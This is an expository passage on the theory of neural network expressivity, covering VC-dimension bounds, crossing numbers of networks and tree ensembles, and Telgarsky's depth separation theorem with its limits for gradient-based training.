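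For the VC dimension, the data are fixed and the weights vary. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a small network with one input x, two ReLU units and the output w₃σ(w₁x) + w₄σ(w₂x). The first-layer units receive the data directly, so their tests w₁x and w₂x have degree 1 in the weights. The second layer multiplies the first layer's outputs by further weights, so when both units are active, the output is x(w₁w₃ + w₂w₄), which has degree 2.

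This is why Telgarsky treats the parameters as inputs to the gates when bounding the VC dimension. Using (1, 1, 1) for ReLU in the resulting formula would wrongly remove a term quadratic in the number of layers. But the description (1, 2, 2) is loose for deep networks. It allows the degree to double at each layer, up to 2^i after i layers, whereas each ReLU layer multiplies the previous outputs by only one new weight, so the true degree is at most i. Bartlett and colleagues get a sharper bound by tracking this slower growth.

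The same distinction applies to trees, where the parameters are the coefficients of the splits, the leaf values and the weights of the trees.

| Gate | Inputs vary, parameters fixed | Parameters vary, inputs are fixed data | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 2) |
| Tree with two splits | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Weighted sum of two such trees | (4, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 2) | (4, 2, 2) |

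### Related definitions

A piecewise polynomial activation is a function of one variable whose pieces are intervals. Applying it to a weighted sum of inputs gives a gate, but some gates, such as the maximum of two numbers, do not have this form. The maximum is not constant along any line, whereas a unit σ(a·v + b) is constant along every line perpendicular to a, whatever the activation σ.

In real algebraic geometry, a semi-algebraic set is one defined by combining finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities with "and" and "or". A semi-algebraic function is one whose graph is such a set. Every gate is a semi-algebraic function, but the converse fails, and Telgarsky admits that the name is "somewhat abused". For example, the Euclidean norm r = √(v₁² + v₂²) is semi-algebraic, because its graph is given by r ≥ 0 and r² = v₁² + v₂². On the line v₂ = 1 it equals √(v₁² + 1), which is not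 a polynomial on any interval because v₁² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, so the norm is not a gate. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, handle norms in a regression penalty by introducing extra variables that satisfy polynomial constraints like r ≥ 0 and r² = v₁² + v₂².

The Boolean formulas in the Goldberg–Jerrum theorem output true or false, whereas a gate outputs a number that other gates can use. We can turn a whole network into one formula, but this usually takes many more tests. For the small network above, Bartlett and colleagues need five: w₁x > 0, w₂x > 0, and one test of the output for each combination in which at least one unit is active. With U units whose activations have p pieces, their construction needs up to almost 2(1 + p)^U tests, because a unit's input is a different polynomial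 for each combination of pieces that the earlier units are on. Each possible output polynomial is a separate test in such a formula, so the number of terms does matter, but only inside a logarithm. Keeping the gates separate lets us count the cells one layer at a time.

### Programs made of arithmetic and branches

A GJ algorithm, named after Goldberg and Jerrum, is a program that can add, subtract, multiply and divide real numbers and branch on conditions of the form "if v ≥ 0". Bartlett, Indyk and Wagner (2022) describe its complexity by two numbers in *Generalization Bounds for Data-Driven Numerical Linear Algebra*. The degree Δ is the highest degree of any expression the program computes from its inputs, and the predicate complexity Λ is the number of distinct expressions on which it branches.

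Researchers use such programs to study how much data it takes to tune an algorithm. Suppose an algorithm has k adjustable parameters, which we choose by its average loss on a sample of problems. The amount of data needed depends on the pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions. It is the largest N for which some N problems and N thresholds let us place the N losses above or below their thresholds in all 2^N ways by varying the parameters. If, for every problem and threshold, a GJ algorithm can decide from the parameters whether the loss exceeds the threshold, then the pseudo-dimension is at most of order k log(ΔΛ).

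Goldberg and Jerrum originally stated a bound of order k times the program's running time. The newer version can be much smaller. For example, finding the minimum of r numbers takes about r steps, so the original bound is of order kr. But the program branches only on the r(r − 1)/2 differences between the numbers, as in the gate for the maximum, and these have degree 1, so the newer bound is of order k log r.

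Any gate is easy to write as a GJ algorithm that evaluates the tests, branches on the results and computes the output. Not every GJ algorithm is a gate, because GJ algorithms can divide and so can compute 1/v, which is not a gate. Sign patterns can still be counted when there is division, since P/Q has the same sign as the polynomial PQ.

The program does not have to resemble the algorithm under study, as *Provably data-driven projection method for quadratic programming* (2025) points out. Each problem can have its own program, which can use any fact about that problem, including the optimal solution, without computing it. Bartlett, Indyk and Wagner study an algorithm that relies on a singular value decomposition, which has no obvious GJ algorithm, so they approximate the algorithm's loss to within ε by one that repeated matrix multiplication can compute. *Generalization Guarantees on Data-Driven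 Tuning of Gradient Descent with Langevin Updates* (2026) uses GJ algorithms to study the tuning of a training method that adds random noise to its steps.

The number of pieces can matter when the loss is the result of an optimisation. Nguyen and Nguyen consider p hyperparameters, such as the strength of a penalty, and a loss that is a minimum over d model parameters. The function they minimise has M boundary polynomials and T pieces, with all degrees at most Δ. It almost fits the definition of a gate, except that its pieces depend on whether each boundary polynomial is positive, negative or zero. Their upper bound on the pseudo-dimension is of order p log T + pd log(M + d) + pd log Δ. The p log T term appears because the minimum depends on all the pieces that the model parameters can reach, while evaluating a gate at one point involves a single cell. They also prove a lower bound of order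 p log T, but M is about half of T in their example, so this bound does not show that T matters separately from M.

### Functions that are not gates

Along a line, a gate has finitely many polynomial pieces, so beyond some point it equals a single polynomial. This rules out several common functions:

- The exponential e^z grows faster than any polynomial.
- The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) approaches 1 without reaching it, but a polynomial that stays bounded as z grows must be constant.
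- Softmax turns numbers z₁, …, z_n into positive weights e^(z_i)/(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_n)) that add up to 1. For the two inputs z and 0, the first weight is the sigmoid of z.
- The sine has infinitely many separate zeros.

A function that is not a semi-algebraic gate can still give a finite VC dimension. *Structure of universal formulas* (Yarotsky, 2023) states a theorem for formulas built from arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms, sines and arcsines, with inputs between 0 and 1. The VC dimension is finite if the formula is well defined and the arguments of every sine stay within a fixed bounded interval. The theorem covers sigmoid and softmax, but explicit bounds for them require methods other than Warren's.

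Without the restriction on the sine, the VC dimension can be infinite, as it is for the one-parameter classifiers 1[sin(ax) > 0] mentioned earlier. An exercise in *Statistical Machine Learning (WS2025/26) Seminar*, from the Czech Technical University, shows how to choose a. Take the points x_i = 10^(−i) for i = 1, …, m and any desired labels. Let b_i be 0 if x_i should get label 1, and 1 if it should get label 0. Then set

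a = π(1 + 10b₁ + 100b₂ + … + 10^m·b_m).

For the labels 1, 0, 1 this gives a = 101π. The values of ax at the three points are 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, whose sines are positive, negative and positive, as required.

In general, ax_i/π is the sum of an even integer, the digit b_i and a fraction strictly between 0 and 1. The even integer does not affect the sine. The fraction alone would make the sine positive, and adding b_i = 1 reverses the sign. So for every m, the m points can receive any labels.

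The parameter a stores the labels in its decimal digits, which requires numbers of unlimited size. If a computer stores a in 64 bits, there are at most 2^64 classifiers and the VC dimension is at most 64. The class also can't shatter every set of points, despite its infinite VC dimension. Yarotsky shows that no sine wave has the signs +, +, +, −, + at five equally spaced points. For spacing v, the values at a point's two neighbors sum to 2 cos v times the value at that point. The first three signs require cos v to be positive, and the last three require it to be negative.

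Low degree alone does not prevent this problem. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) considers a square wave g(z), which is 1 if the integer part of z is odd and 0 otherwise. Each piece is constant, so the degree is zero. In the plane, consider the classifiers g(w·x), where w is a vector of length 1 at angle θ to the horizontal axis. At the i-th of the points (2, 0), (4, 0), (8, 0) and so on, w·x is 2^i cos θ, and its integer part is odd exactly when the i-th binary digit of cos θ is 1. By choosing θ, we can produce any labels on any number of these points, so the VC dimension is again infinite. The square wave is not a semi-algebraic gate, because it has infinitely many pieces and a gate has only finitely many tests.

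## The crossing number of a function along a line

For a function f of one real variable, the crossing number Cr(f) is the smallest number of intervals into which we can divide the line so that the label 1[f ≥ 1/2] is constant on each. Telgarsky uses the crossing number to count oscillations. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) adds the word "smallest", which matters because we could always divide an interval further. An interval may be infinitely long or consist of a single point. The ReLU function has crossing number 2, since its label changes once, at x = 1/2. The function 1/2 − x² has crossing number 3, because it reaches 1/2 only at x = 0, and that point forms its own interval.

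If f has several inputs, we restrict it to a line h(z) = b + za, where b is a starting point and a is a direction. Then f(h(z)) depends only on z, and its crossing number is Cr(f∘h). Suppose a classifier assigns 1 to a closed disc and 0 to the rest of the plane. Its crossing number is 1 along a line that misses the disc and 3 along a line through the interior. It is also 3 along a tangent, because the classifier is 1 at the point of contact and 0 on either side. The bounds below hold for every line. They rely on the line being straight, which gives each input coordinate degree at most 1 in z, so a polynomial of degree α in the inputs has degree at most α in z.

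### Crossings and pieces

A function can have many linear pieces but a small crossing number. Suppose a triangle wave rises from 1 to 2 and falls back a thousand times, and equals 1 everywhere else. It has 2,002 linear pieces, but its label is always 1, so its crossing number is 1. Subtracting 1 from the wave leaves the number of pieces unchanged but raises the crossing number to 2,001.

In the other direction, pieces do limit crossings. If f consists of t polynomial pieces of degree at most α, then

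Cr(f) ≤ t(1 + α).

Inside a piece, the label can only change at a root of p − 1/2, where p is the polynomial for that piece. If p equals 1/2 everywhere, the label never changes. Otherwise there are at most α roots, counted with multiplicity. At a root where p touches 1/2 from below, the label changes from 0 to 1 and back, but such a root has multiplicity at least two, so it counts at least twice. Each piece therefore splits into at most 1 + α intervals on which the label is constant.

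For linear pieces, this bound is 2t. A sawtooth that climbs from 0 to 1 on each piece and then jumps back to 0 attains the bound. A continuous function can't jump past 1/2 between pieces, so each change of label requires a separate root, and the bound improves to tα + 1. For example, |x| has two linear pieces and crossing number 3.

To bound the crossing number of a network, we have to track pieces through the layers and convert them to crossings only at the end, because the crossing numbers of two functions don't bound the crossing number of their sum. For example, the function 1/4 + (1/8) sin x never reaches 1/2, so its crossing number is 1. Adding it to itself gives 1/2 + (1/4) sin x, whose crossing number is infinite.

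### Adding and composing

Let f and g be piecewise linear functions with N₁ and N₂ pieces. The sum f + g is linear wherever both f and g are, so every boundary between its pieces is a boundary of f or g. There are at most (N₁ − 1) + (N₂ − 1) such boundaries, so f + g has at most N₁ + N₂ − 1 pieces.

The composition f(g(x)) can have far more pieces. On each piece of g, g(x) steadily increases, steadily decreases or stays constant, so it crosses each boundary between pieces of f at most once. Each piece of g therefore splits into at most N₁ parts, and f∘g has at most N₁N₂ pieces. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, proves this rule and a version of the addition rule without the −1.

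Crossings can grow just as fast. A zigzag on the interval [0, 1] is a continuous function that climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, climbs again, and so on. Suppose f and g are zigzags with ten pieces each. Every piece of g takes all the values between 0 and 1, so f∘g contains ten complete copies of f, half of them reversed, and its label changes 100 times. The sum f + g has at most 19 pieces, so its label changes at most 19 times. Telgarsky's *Deep learning theory lecture notes* point out that the composition rule is hard to make tight, because the values of each piece of g must reach every piece of f. Most functions, unlike these zigzags, do not meet this condition.

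Polynomials follow a similar pattern. The sum of two polynomials of degree 10 has degree at most 10, while their composition has degree 100.

A bound can be far too large if it multiplies piece counts that should be added. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) has an adjustable function of one variable on every edge and adds up the results at each node. Suppose each function is continuous and piecewise linear with at most k pieces. Schoots and colleagues bounded the number of linear regions by multiplying the k choices for every edge in the network. A network with one input, two hidden layers of ten nodes and one output has 120 edges, so their bound is k^120. But the boundaries from edges in the same layer add up, and the counts multiply only from one layer to the next. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (Su and Liu, 2026) proves that for fixed layer widths the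 true maximum for this network grows like k³.

### The composition rule for gates

The layers of a network combine both operations, since a gate first combines several inputs and then branches on the result. Let a (t, α, β) gate, with t tests of degree α and outputs of degree β, have k inputs. Suppose that along the line each input is piecewise polynomial, with at most N pieces of degree at most D. If t ≥ 1, the gate's output is again piecewise polynomial, with at most

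tkN(1 + αD) pieces of degree at most βD.

The proof again uses the fact that overlaying partitions creates no new cuts. A partition of the line into N intervals has N − 1 cuts, so k such partitions combine into at most k(N − 1) + 1 intervals. A cut just before a point and a cut just after it count as different, since the point may belong to either neighbouring interval. Telgarsky proves the simpler bound kN by checking the open and closed endpoints case by case.

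The rule then follows in three steps:

1. Overlay the partitions of the k inputs. This gives at most kN intervals, and on each of them every input is a single polynomial of degree at most D.
2. On each of these intervals, a test q is a polynomial of degree at most α in the inputs, so it has degree at most αD in z. Its result changes at most αD times. Each test therefore divides the line into at most kN(1 + αD) intervals.
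3. Overlay the partitions of all t tests, which gives at most tkN(1 + αD) intervals. On each of them no test changes its result, so one fixed polynomial of degree at most β in the inputs gives the output. Its degree in z is at most βD.

For example, the maximum of two numbers is a (1, 1, 1) gate. If its two inputs each have three quadratic pieces, the rule gives a bound of 1 · 2 · 3 · (1 + 2) = 18 pieces. Counting cuts more carefully lowers the bound to 15. The two inputs have four cuts between them, which make five common intervals. On each interval, their difference is a quadratic with at most two sign changes, so the maximum has at most three pieces there.

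### The bound for layered networks

Let m gates, all of type (t, α, β) with t, α, β ≥ 1, form l layers. Layer i has mᵢ gates, each taking only the outputs of layer i − 1 as inputs, and the last layer has one output gate. We apply the composition rule layer by layer.

Along a line, each input coordinate is a single polynomial of degree 1 in z. Substituting these polynomials into the tests and outputs of the first layer turns every first-layer gate into a gate with the one input z, so the number of input coordinates does not appear in the bound. By the composition rule, a first-layer gate has at most t(1 + α) ≤ 2tα pieces of degree at most β.

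Each further layer multiplies the degree by at most β, so the outputs of layer i − 1 have degree at most β^(i−1). If they have at most P pieces, a gate in layer i has at most

t · mᵢ₋₁ · P · (1 + αβ^(i−1)) ≤ 2tαβ^(i−1) · mᵢ₋₁ · P

pieces. Multiplying these factors over all layers, we find that the output gate has at most

(2tα)^l · β^(l(l−1)/2) · m₁m₂…mₗ₋₁

pieces, with degree at most β^l. The conversion from pieces to crossings contributes a factor of 1 + β^l ≤ 2β^l. Finally, mₗ = 1 and the m₁, …, mₗ add up to m, so their product is at most (m/l)^l, the value for equal layers. Together these steps give Telgarsky's bound for every line h:

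Cr(f∘h) ≤ 2(2tmα/l)^l · β^(l²).

The steps above give the smaller exponent l(l+1)/2 for β. Telgarsky gets l² because the last line of the proof replaces the degree β^l with the larger β^(l(l+1)/2). For three layers and β = 2, the smaller exponent gives a factor of 64, while l² gives 512. For ReLU networks, β = 1, so both exponents give the same bound.

This formula has the number of gates in the base and the number of layers in the exponent. Doubling m in a three-layer network multiplies the bound by 8, whatever m is, but each additional layer of a fixed width multiplies the bound again.

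### Thirty ReLU units in three layers

With the weights fixed, a ReLU unit is a (1, 1, 1) gate. For m = 30 and l = 3, the bound is 2 · (2 · 30/3)³ = 2 · 20³ = 16,000.

Most of this number comes from simplifications. Suppose the layers have 15 units, 14 units and one output unit. The composition rule counts the pieces of each unit separately, so if two second-layer units take input from the same first-layer unit and have the same cut as a result, the rule counts that cut twice when the output unit combines them. We can avoid this by using one partition of the line for the whole layer. If the line consists of N intervals on which every unit in a layer is linear, each of the mᵢ units in the next layer adds at most one cut per interval, so the next layer has at most N(1 + mᵢ) intervals.

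| Layer | Units | Pieces per unit, counted separately | Pieces for the whole layer, counted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 14 | 60 | 240 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,680 | 480 |

Counting separately gives at most 2 · 1,680 = 3,360 crossing intervals. The figure of 16,000 is larger because it uses 10³ in place of the product of the layer widths, 15 · 14 · 1 = 210. If we count together, we only need the 240 pieces of the sum u that enters the output unit, because that unit's ReLU does not affect the label (σ(u) ≥ 1/2 exactly when u ≥ 1/2). Since u is continuous, the crossing number is at most 241.

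No smaller bound is possible for these widths. With suitable weights, the first layer can produce a zigzag with 16 pieces and the second can apply a zigzag with 15 pieces to it, so that their composition crosses 1/2 exactly 240 times. More generally, the shared count for a ReLU network is (1 + m₁)(1 + m₂)…(1 + mₗ). Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam showed that this is the maximum number of linear pieces for networks with one input if the layers are wide enough. Su and Liu discuss this result.

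Typical networks fall far below the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that, for networks with random initial weights, the expected number of pieces along a line grows only linearly with the number of units. Their theory and experiments suggest that the number of linear regions stays far below exponential even after training. The crossing bound limits what an architecture can represent under any choice of weights, but it doesn't predict what gradient descent will find.

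### Counting paths

The layered bound assumes that each gate reads only the layer directly before it, and it charges for every possible connection. Bartlett and colleagues give a version that follows the actual wiring. The number of pieces of a unit is at most a constant times the total number of pieces of the units that feed into it. If we apply this repeatedly, back to the input, we get one term for every directed path from the input to the unit. For a network with L layers, whose activations have at most p pieces of degree at most d ≥ 1, they show that the output has at most

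(6p)^L · d^(L(L−1)/2) · γ

pieces, where γ is the number of paths from the input to the output. Each piece has degree at most d^L, so the crossing number is at most 1 + d^L times as large. On a line all input coordinates depend on z alone, so they count as a single input.

The network with layers of 15, 14 and 1 has 15 · 14 = 210 paths. With p = 2 and d = 1, the formula gives a bound of 12³ · 210 = 362,880 pieces. This is much looser than the 1,680 in the table only because the constant 6p is larger than necessary. The composition rule for piecewise linear functions contributes a factor of 2 per ReLU layer, which gives 2³ · 210 = 1,680, as in the table.

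Counting paths lowers the bound when the network has few connections. If every second-layer unit takes input from only two first-layer units, there are 28 paths instead of 210, and the bound drops by a factor of 7.5. The count also covers connections that skip layers, and an edge from the input straight to the output adds one path.

We can also bound the number of paths in terms of the number of parameters. Let Wᵢ be the number of edges that enter layer i. A path either uses one of these edges or skips the layer, so there are at most 1 + Wᵢ options at layer i and at most (1 + W₁)(1 + W₂)…(1 + W_L) paths. This product is at most (2W/L)^L by the same averaging argument as before, so the number of layers is again in the exponent.

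### Tree ensembles

Boosted trees only add. Consider T trees with s splits each. Along a line, every split tests whether some expression cz + e is at least zero, where c and e are fixed numbers, so its result changes at most once. The whole ensemble has Ts splits and therefore at most Ts cuts. Between two neighbouring cuts no split changes its result, so the input stays in the same leaf of every tree and the weighted sum is constant. The ensemble has at most Ts + 1 pieces, and since each piece is constant,

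Cr(f∘h) ≤ Ts + 1.

Some ensembles attain this bound. Consider a step function on the line that alternates between 0 and 1 and has Ts jumps. If we divide the jumps into T groups of s and let each tree produce the jumps of one group, the trees sum to the step function, up to a constant that we can add to the leaves of any one tree. Along a line, T trees with s splits each can therefore produce as many crossings as a single tree with Ts splits, and no more.

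Telgarsky's bound for t trees with k nodes each is 2tk. It counts leaves as nodes, so a tree with s splits has k = 2s + 1, and the bound becomes 4ts + 2t. For 500 trees with seven splits each, this is 15,000, compared with 3,501 from the direct count. Including the leaves makes the bound about twice as large. The general composition rule doubles it again, because it counts the two intervals each test creates instead of the one cut between them.

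An ensemble needs 240 splits to match the 241 intervals of the 30-unit network. This gap grows quickly with more layers, which is the basis of Telgarsky's theorem that some deep networks cannot be approximated well by ensembles or shallow networks of moderate size.

### Do few crossings imply a small VC dimension?

On the real line, a class of functions whose labels change over at most c intervals cannot produce alternating labels on c + 1 points, so its VC dimension is at most c. For tree ensembles with a single input feature, this bound is exact. The ensembles can produce every step function with up to Ts jumps, so they shatter any Ts + 1 points, and their VC dimension is Ts + 1.

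The argument also works for networks with one input. The network with layers of 15, 14 and 1 units has 269 parameters, and its VC dimension is at most 241. But the crossing bound soon becomes useless as networks get deeper. For a network with ten hidden layers of ten ReLU units and a linear output, the bound is about 26 billion, although the network has only 1,021 parameters.

In the plane, a class of classifiers can have infinite VC dimension even if each classifier has a small crossing number along every line. One example is the class of classifiers that assign 1 to a convex set and 0 to everything else. A line meets a convex set in at most one interval, so the crossing number is at most 3 along every line. Given n points on a circle, the convex hull of any subset (the smallest convex set that contains it) contains none of the other points, because no point of a circle lies in the convex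 hull of other points of that circle. Convex sets therefore produce all 2^n labellings of the points for every n, so their VC dimension is infinite.

The crossing number does not capture this because it restricts only the labels of points on a common line. A line meets a circle in at most two points, and a limit of three intervals allows any labels on two points. High-dimensional data also usually have no three points on a line.

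The number of parameters grows in this example because picking out a subset of n points may take a polygon with as many corners as the subset has points, and each corner has two coordinates. Polygons limited to k corners have 2k parameters and a VC dimension of 2k + 1. The crossing number is at most 3 whether or not we limit the number of corners.

The layered bound has the same limitation. It does not depend on the number of inputs, whereas the VC dimension of a single ReLU unit with adjustable weights grows with that number, as it does for half-spaces. An upper bound on the VC dimension must therefore account for the parameters, which requires Warren's bound instead of root counting.

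## What crossing numbers show about depth

Telgarsky used the difference between adding and composing functions to prove that some small deep networks compute functions that much larger shallow networks and tree ensembles cannot approximate. The proof combines upper bounds on the crossing numbers of shallow networks and tree ensembles, a deep network whose output crosses 1/2 very often, and a lemma that converts a gap in crossing numbers into a lower bound on approximation error.

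### Iterating the triangle map

The triangle map is

f(z) = σ(2σ(z) − 4σ(z − 1/2)).

Three ReLU units in two layers can compute a function that rises from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = 1/2, falls back to 0 at z = 1, and is 0 everywhere else.

On [0, 1], f is a zigzag with two pieces, each of which takes all the values between 0 and 1. Every further iteration therefore doubles the number of triangles. Writing f^k for f applied k times, f^k has 2^(k−1) peaks of height 1. It crosses 1/2 twice per peak, at evenly spaced points, so

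Cr(f^k) = 2^k + 1.

Three iterations use nine units and give nine crossing intervals. Twenty iterations use 60 units in 40 layers and give 1,048,577.

### The counting lemma

Let f and g be any two functions on the line, and divide the line into the Cr(f) intervals on which the label of f is constant. The lemma states that g has the opposite label throughout at least a fraction

½ (1 − 2Cr(g)/Cr(f))

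of these intervals.

The proof uses the fact that the label of g changes at Cr(g) − 1 places. Each change cuts through at most one of f's intervals, so at least Cr(f) − Cr(g) + 1 of f's intervals lie entirely inside some interval on which g's label is constant. If n of them lie inside the same interval of g, their labels alternate while g's label stays the same, so g is wrong throughout at least (n − 1)/2 of them. Summing over the Cr(g) intervals of g shows that g is wrong throughout at least ½(Cr(f) − 2Cr(g) + 1) of f's intervals, and dividing by Cr(f) gives the lemma.

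This argument does not use the fact that g's labels also alternate. Using it gives a better bound. Suppose g is wrong throughout D of f's intervals. Then g agrees with f at some point in each of the others. If two neighbouring intervals both contain such a point, g must change its label between the two points. The Cr(f) − D intervals with a point of agreement form at most D + 1 unbroken runs, so g changes its label at least Cr(f) − 2D − 1 times. Hence D ≥ ½(Cr(f) − Cr(g)), and the fraction D/Cr(f) is at least ½(1 − Cr(g)/Cr(f)). This bound is the best possible up to rounding, because g can match f on the first Cr(g) intervals and stay constant after that.

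### The separation theorem

Telgarsky's theorem holds for every k ≥ 1 and every number of inputs d. There is a function f, computed by a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 nodes, such that the average of |f(x) − g(x)| over the cube [0, 1]^d is at least 1/64 whenever g is one of the following:

- a network of (t, α, β) gates with at most k layers and at most 2^k/(tαβ) nodes
- a weighted sum of decision trees with at most 2^(k³) nodes in total

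The target f applies the triangle map K = k³ + 4 times to the first input and ignores the others. Fixing the other inputs gives a line on which f has crossing number 2^K + 1. The crossing bounds limit g to 2^(K−2) intervals on this line, so by the counting lemma, g has the wrong label throughout at least a quarter of f's intervals.

Wrong labels imply a large error here because f swings all the way between 0 and 1. Two functions that stay near 1/2 can lie on opposite sides of it and still be close. If g is on the other side of 1/2 from f, |f − g| is at least |f − 1/2|, whose graph over one interval is a triangle of height 1/2. Its base is 2^(−K), or half that at the two ends of [0, 1], so its area is at least 2^(−K)/8. The areas for a quarter of the 2^K + 1 intervals add up to more than 1/32. Telgarsky estimates the areas more loosely and gets 1/64. Averaging over all lines parallel to the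 first axis completes the proof.

The gap between the deep network and tree ensembles is already large at k = 3, where the deep network has 93 nodes and no ensemble with up to 2^27 (about 134 million) tree nodes approximates it. The theorem rules out shallow networks with more nodes than the deep one only when k is at least 13. At k = 13, the deep network has 6,603 nodes in 4,402 layers, and the theorem rules out shallow networks with up to 8,192 nodes in 13 layers.

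The exponent is k³ because the theorem allows gates of high degree: the crossing bound contains the factor β^(k²), and β can be as large as 2^k. For ReLU networks β = 1, so the same argument needs only k² + 4 iterations. Zhao states the theorem in this form, where a network with O(L²) layers and units computes a function that networks with L layers and 2^L units can only approximate with an error of at least 1/32.

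### Twenty iterations in numbers

The target with 20 iterations has 1,048,577 crossing intervals. An ensemble of T trees with 63 splits each, the size of a full tree with six levels of splits, has at most 63T + 1. By the counting lemma, an ensemble of 1,000 such trees has the wrong label throughout at least 44 percent of the target's intervals, while a constant label is wrong on about 50 percent. The lemma's bound drops below one quarter only when 63T + 1 exceeds a quarter of the target's count, which takes roughly 4,160 trees, or 262,000 splits, compared with the network's 60 units. Under the sharper version of the lemma, it takes about 8,320 trees. Reproducing every label takes 16,645 trees.

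Shallow networks do much better than ensembles because even a few layers can compose functions. On [0, 1], a zigzag with p linear pieces takes one hidden layer of p units, with one unit for the initial slope and one for each bend. A wider layer can therefore compute several iterations at once. The table shows how many units it takes to compute all 20 iterations exactly on [0, 1], not counting the output unit.

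| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Total units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 |

(The last row needs fewer than 60 units because the outer ReLU of the triangle map does nothing on [0, 1], so the next layer can absorb it.)

This target separates deep networks from ensembles and from networks with one hidden layer, but a network with four hidden layers computes it with 128 units. In general, a network with l hidden layers needs l·2^(K/l) units for K iterations. The number of units is exponential only if K is much larger than l, so the theorem compares k layers with a number of layers that grows like k² or k³.

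### Periodic points

In papers from 2019 and 2020, Chatziafratis and co-authors extended the separation from the triangle map to other maps whose iterates oscillate more and more. They did this by looking at the maps' periodic points, which return to themselves after a fixed number of iterations. The triangle map, for example, sends 2/7 to 4/7, then to 6/7, and then back to 2/7, so these points have period 3.

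Iterating any continuous map with a point of period 3 produces exponentially many oscillations. Suppose a < b < c and the map sends a to b, b to c, and c to a. (The only other possible order is the mirror image.) Then the image of [a, b] covers [b, c], and the image of [b, c] covers both [a, b] and [b, c]. Let A_k and B_k be the numbers of separate pieces of [a, b] and [b, c] whose images are guaranteed to cover [b, c] after k iterations. These satisfy the Fibonacci recursion, A_(k+1) = B_k and B_(k+1) = A_k + B_k, so they grow by a factor of about 1.618 per iteration. After 20 iterations there are at least 17,711 pieces in total, and the iterated map crosses every level between b and c on each one.

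By contrast, iterating the map 1 − x does not increase the number of crossings. All its points have period 1 or 2, and its iterates alternate between 1 − x and x.

### Is the target too artificial?

Few people would want to learn a function like the iterated triangle map, which alternates at a single, extremely fine scale and has a slope that reaches 2^k. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, points out that rescaling cannot remove this exponential factor. Stretching the input makes the slope moderate but the domain exponentially large, and shrinking the output makes the differences between its values exponentially small.

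However, the same map is useful for building ordinary functions. For x between 0 and 1,

x − x² = f(x)/4 + f²(x)/16 + f³(x)/64 + …,

where the exponents on f count iterations. Ten terms give x² with an error of at most 4^(−11), or about 2.4 × 10^(−7), and a deep network can compute them with about three units per iteration. With one hidden layer, the same accuracy takes over 700 units, because a linear piece of length h has an error of at least h²/8 somewhere. Depth therefore also helps with smooth functions, but the advantage depends on how much accuracy we need. Safran credits Liang and Srikant, Yarotsky, and Safran and Shamir with results of this kind for smooth and other natural functions.

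### Can gradient descent find such functions?

The separation theorem is about which functions a network can represent, but training may never find the weights with which a deep network computes such a function. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, argue that this failure is typical for the functions that most strongly separate deep from shallow networks.

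Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's main example is the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of [0, 1], then the middle thirds of the two remaining intervals, and so on for n rounds. Points that remain are labelled positive and points in the gaps negative. A deep network can represent these labels with few units by folding the two halves onto each other in each round. But if all the negative examples lie in the gaps from the last round, the intervals that contain the data are so short that a randomly initialised network probably has no bend inside any of them. A function that is linear on each interval can't separate the middle third from the outer thirds, and the examples' contributions to the gradient cancel. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the gradient is zero with high probability and the error is 1/2.

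If more of the negative examples lie in the larger gaps, a shallow network can get some of the labels right, and training a deep one works much better. In experiments on a two-dimensional Cantor set with five levels and 50,000 training examples, the best five-layer networks had almost no error when the negative examples were spread evenly over the levels, but accuracy fell sharply when they were concentrated at the finest levels. On a fractal based on the Sierpinski triangle, how the negative examples were distributed made no difference for sufficiently wide networks. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that if shallow networks do hardly better than guessing, gradient-based training of deep networks also fails.

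Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this for gradient descent and applied it to the labels of the iterated triangle map in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. After polynomially many steps from a standard random initialisation, the loss has barely changed, even if the network is deep enough to represent the function exactly. The proof assumes exact gradients and differentiable activations, so it doesn't cover ReLU or stochastic gradient descent, which computes its steps from sampled examples. With one example per step, stochastic gradient descent can in principle imitate any efficient learning algorithm, so proving that it fails would require unproven assumptions about computational hardness.

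These results undermine the theorem as an explanation of why deep networks succeed in practice. Its negative half still holds, because no training method can make a shallow network compute what it cannot represent. Deep networks can also learn some functions that shallow ones cannot approximate well. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, construct such functions from products of inputs that are +1 or −1. With 16 inputs, the function is a weighted sum of eight products of two inputs, four products of four, two products of eight, and the product of all 16. Each larger product multiplies two products from the level before, so a deep network can find the pairs first and multiply them to get the next level.

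Ren and colleagues prove that a network whose depth is logarithmic in the number of inputs learns such functions efficiently, while networks of constant depth and polynomial width have an error of at least 1/4. The lower bound requires smooth activations and limits on the weights, and the training method is layer-by-layer coordinate descent, not ordinary gradient descent. The result does not contradict the conjecture, because a shallow network can still do better than guessing by learning the short products, which are intermediate steps that the triangle wave lacks.

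### Linear regions in trained networks

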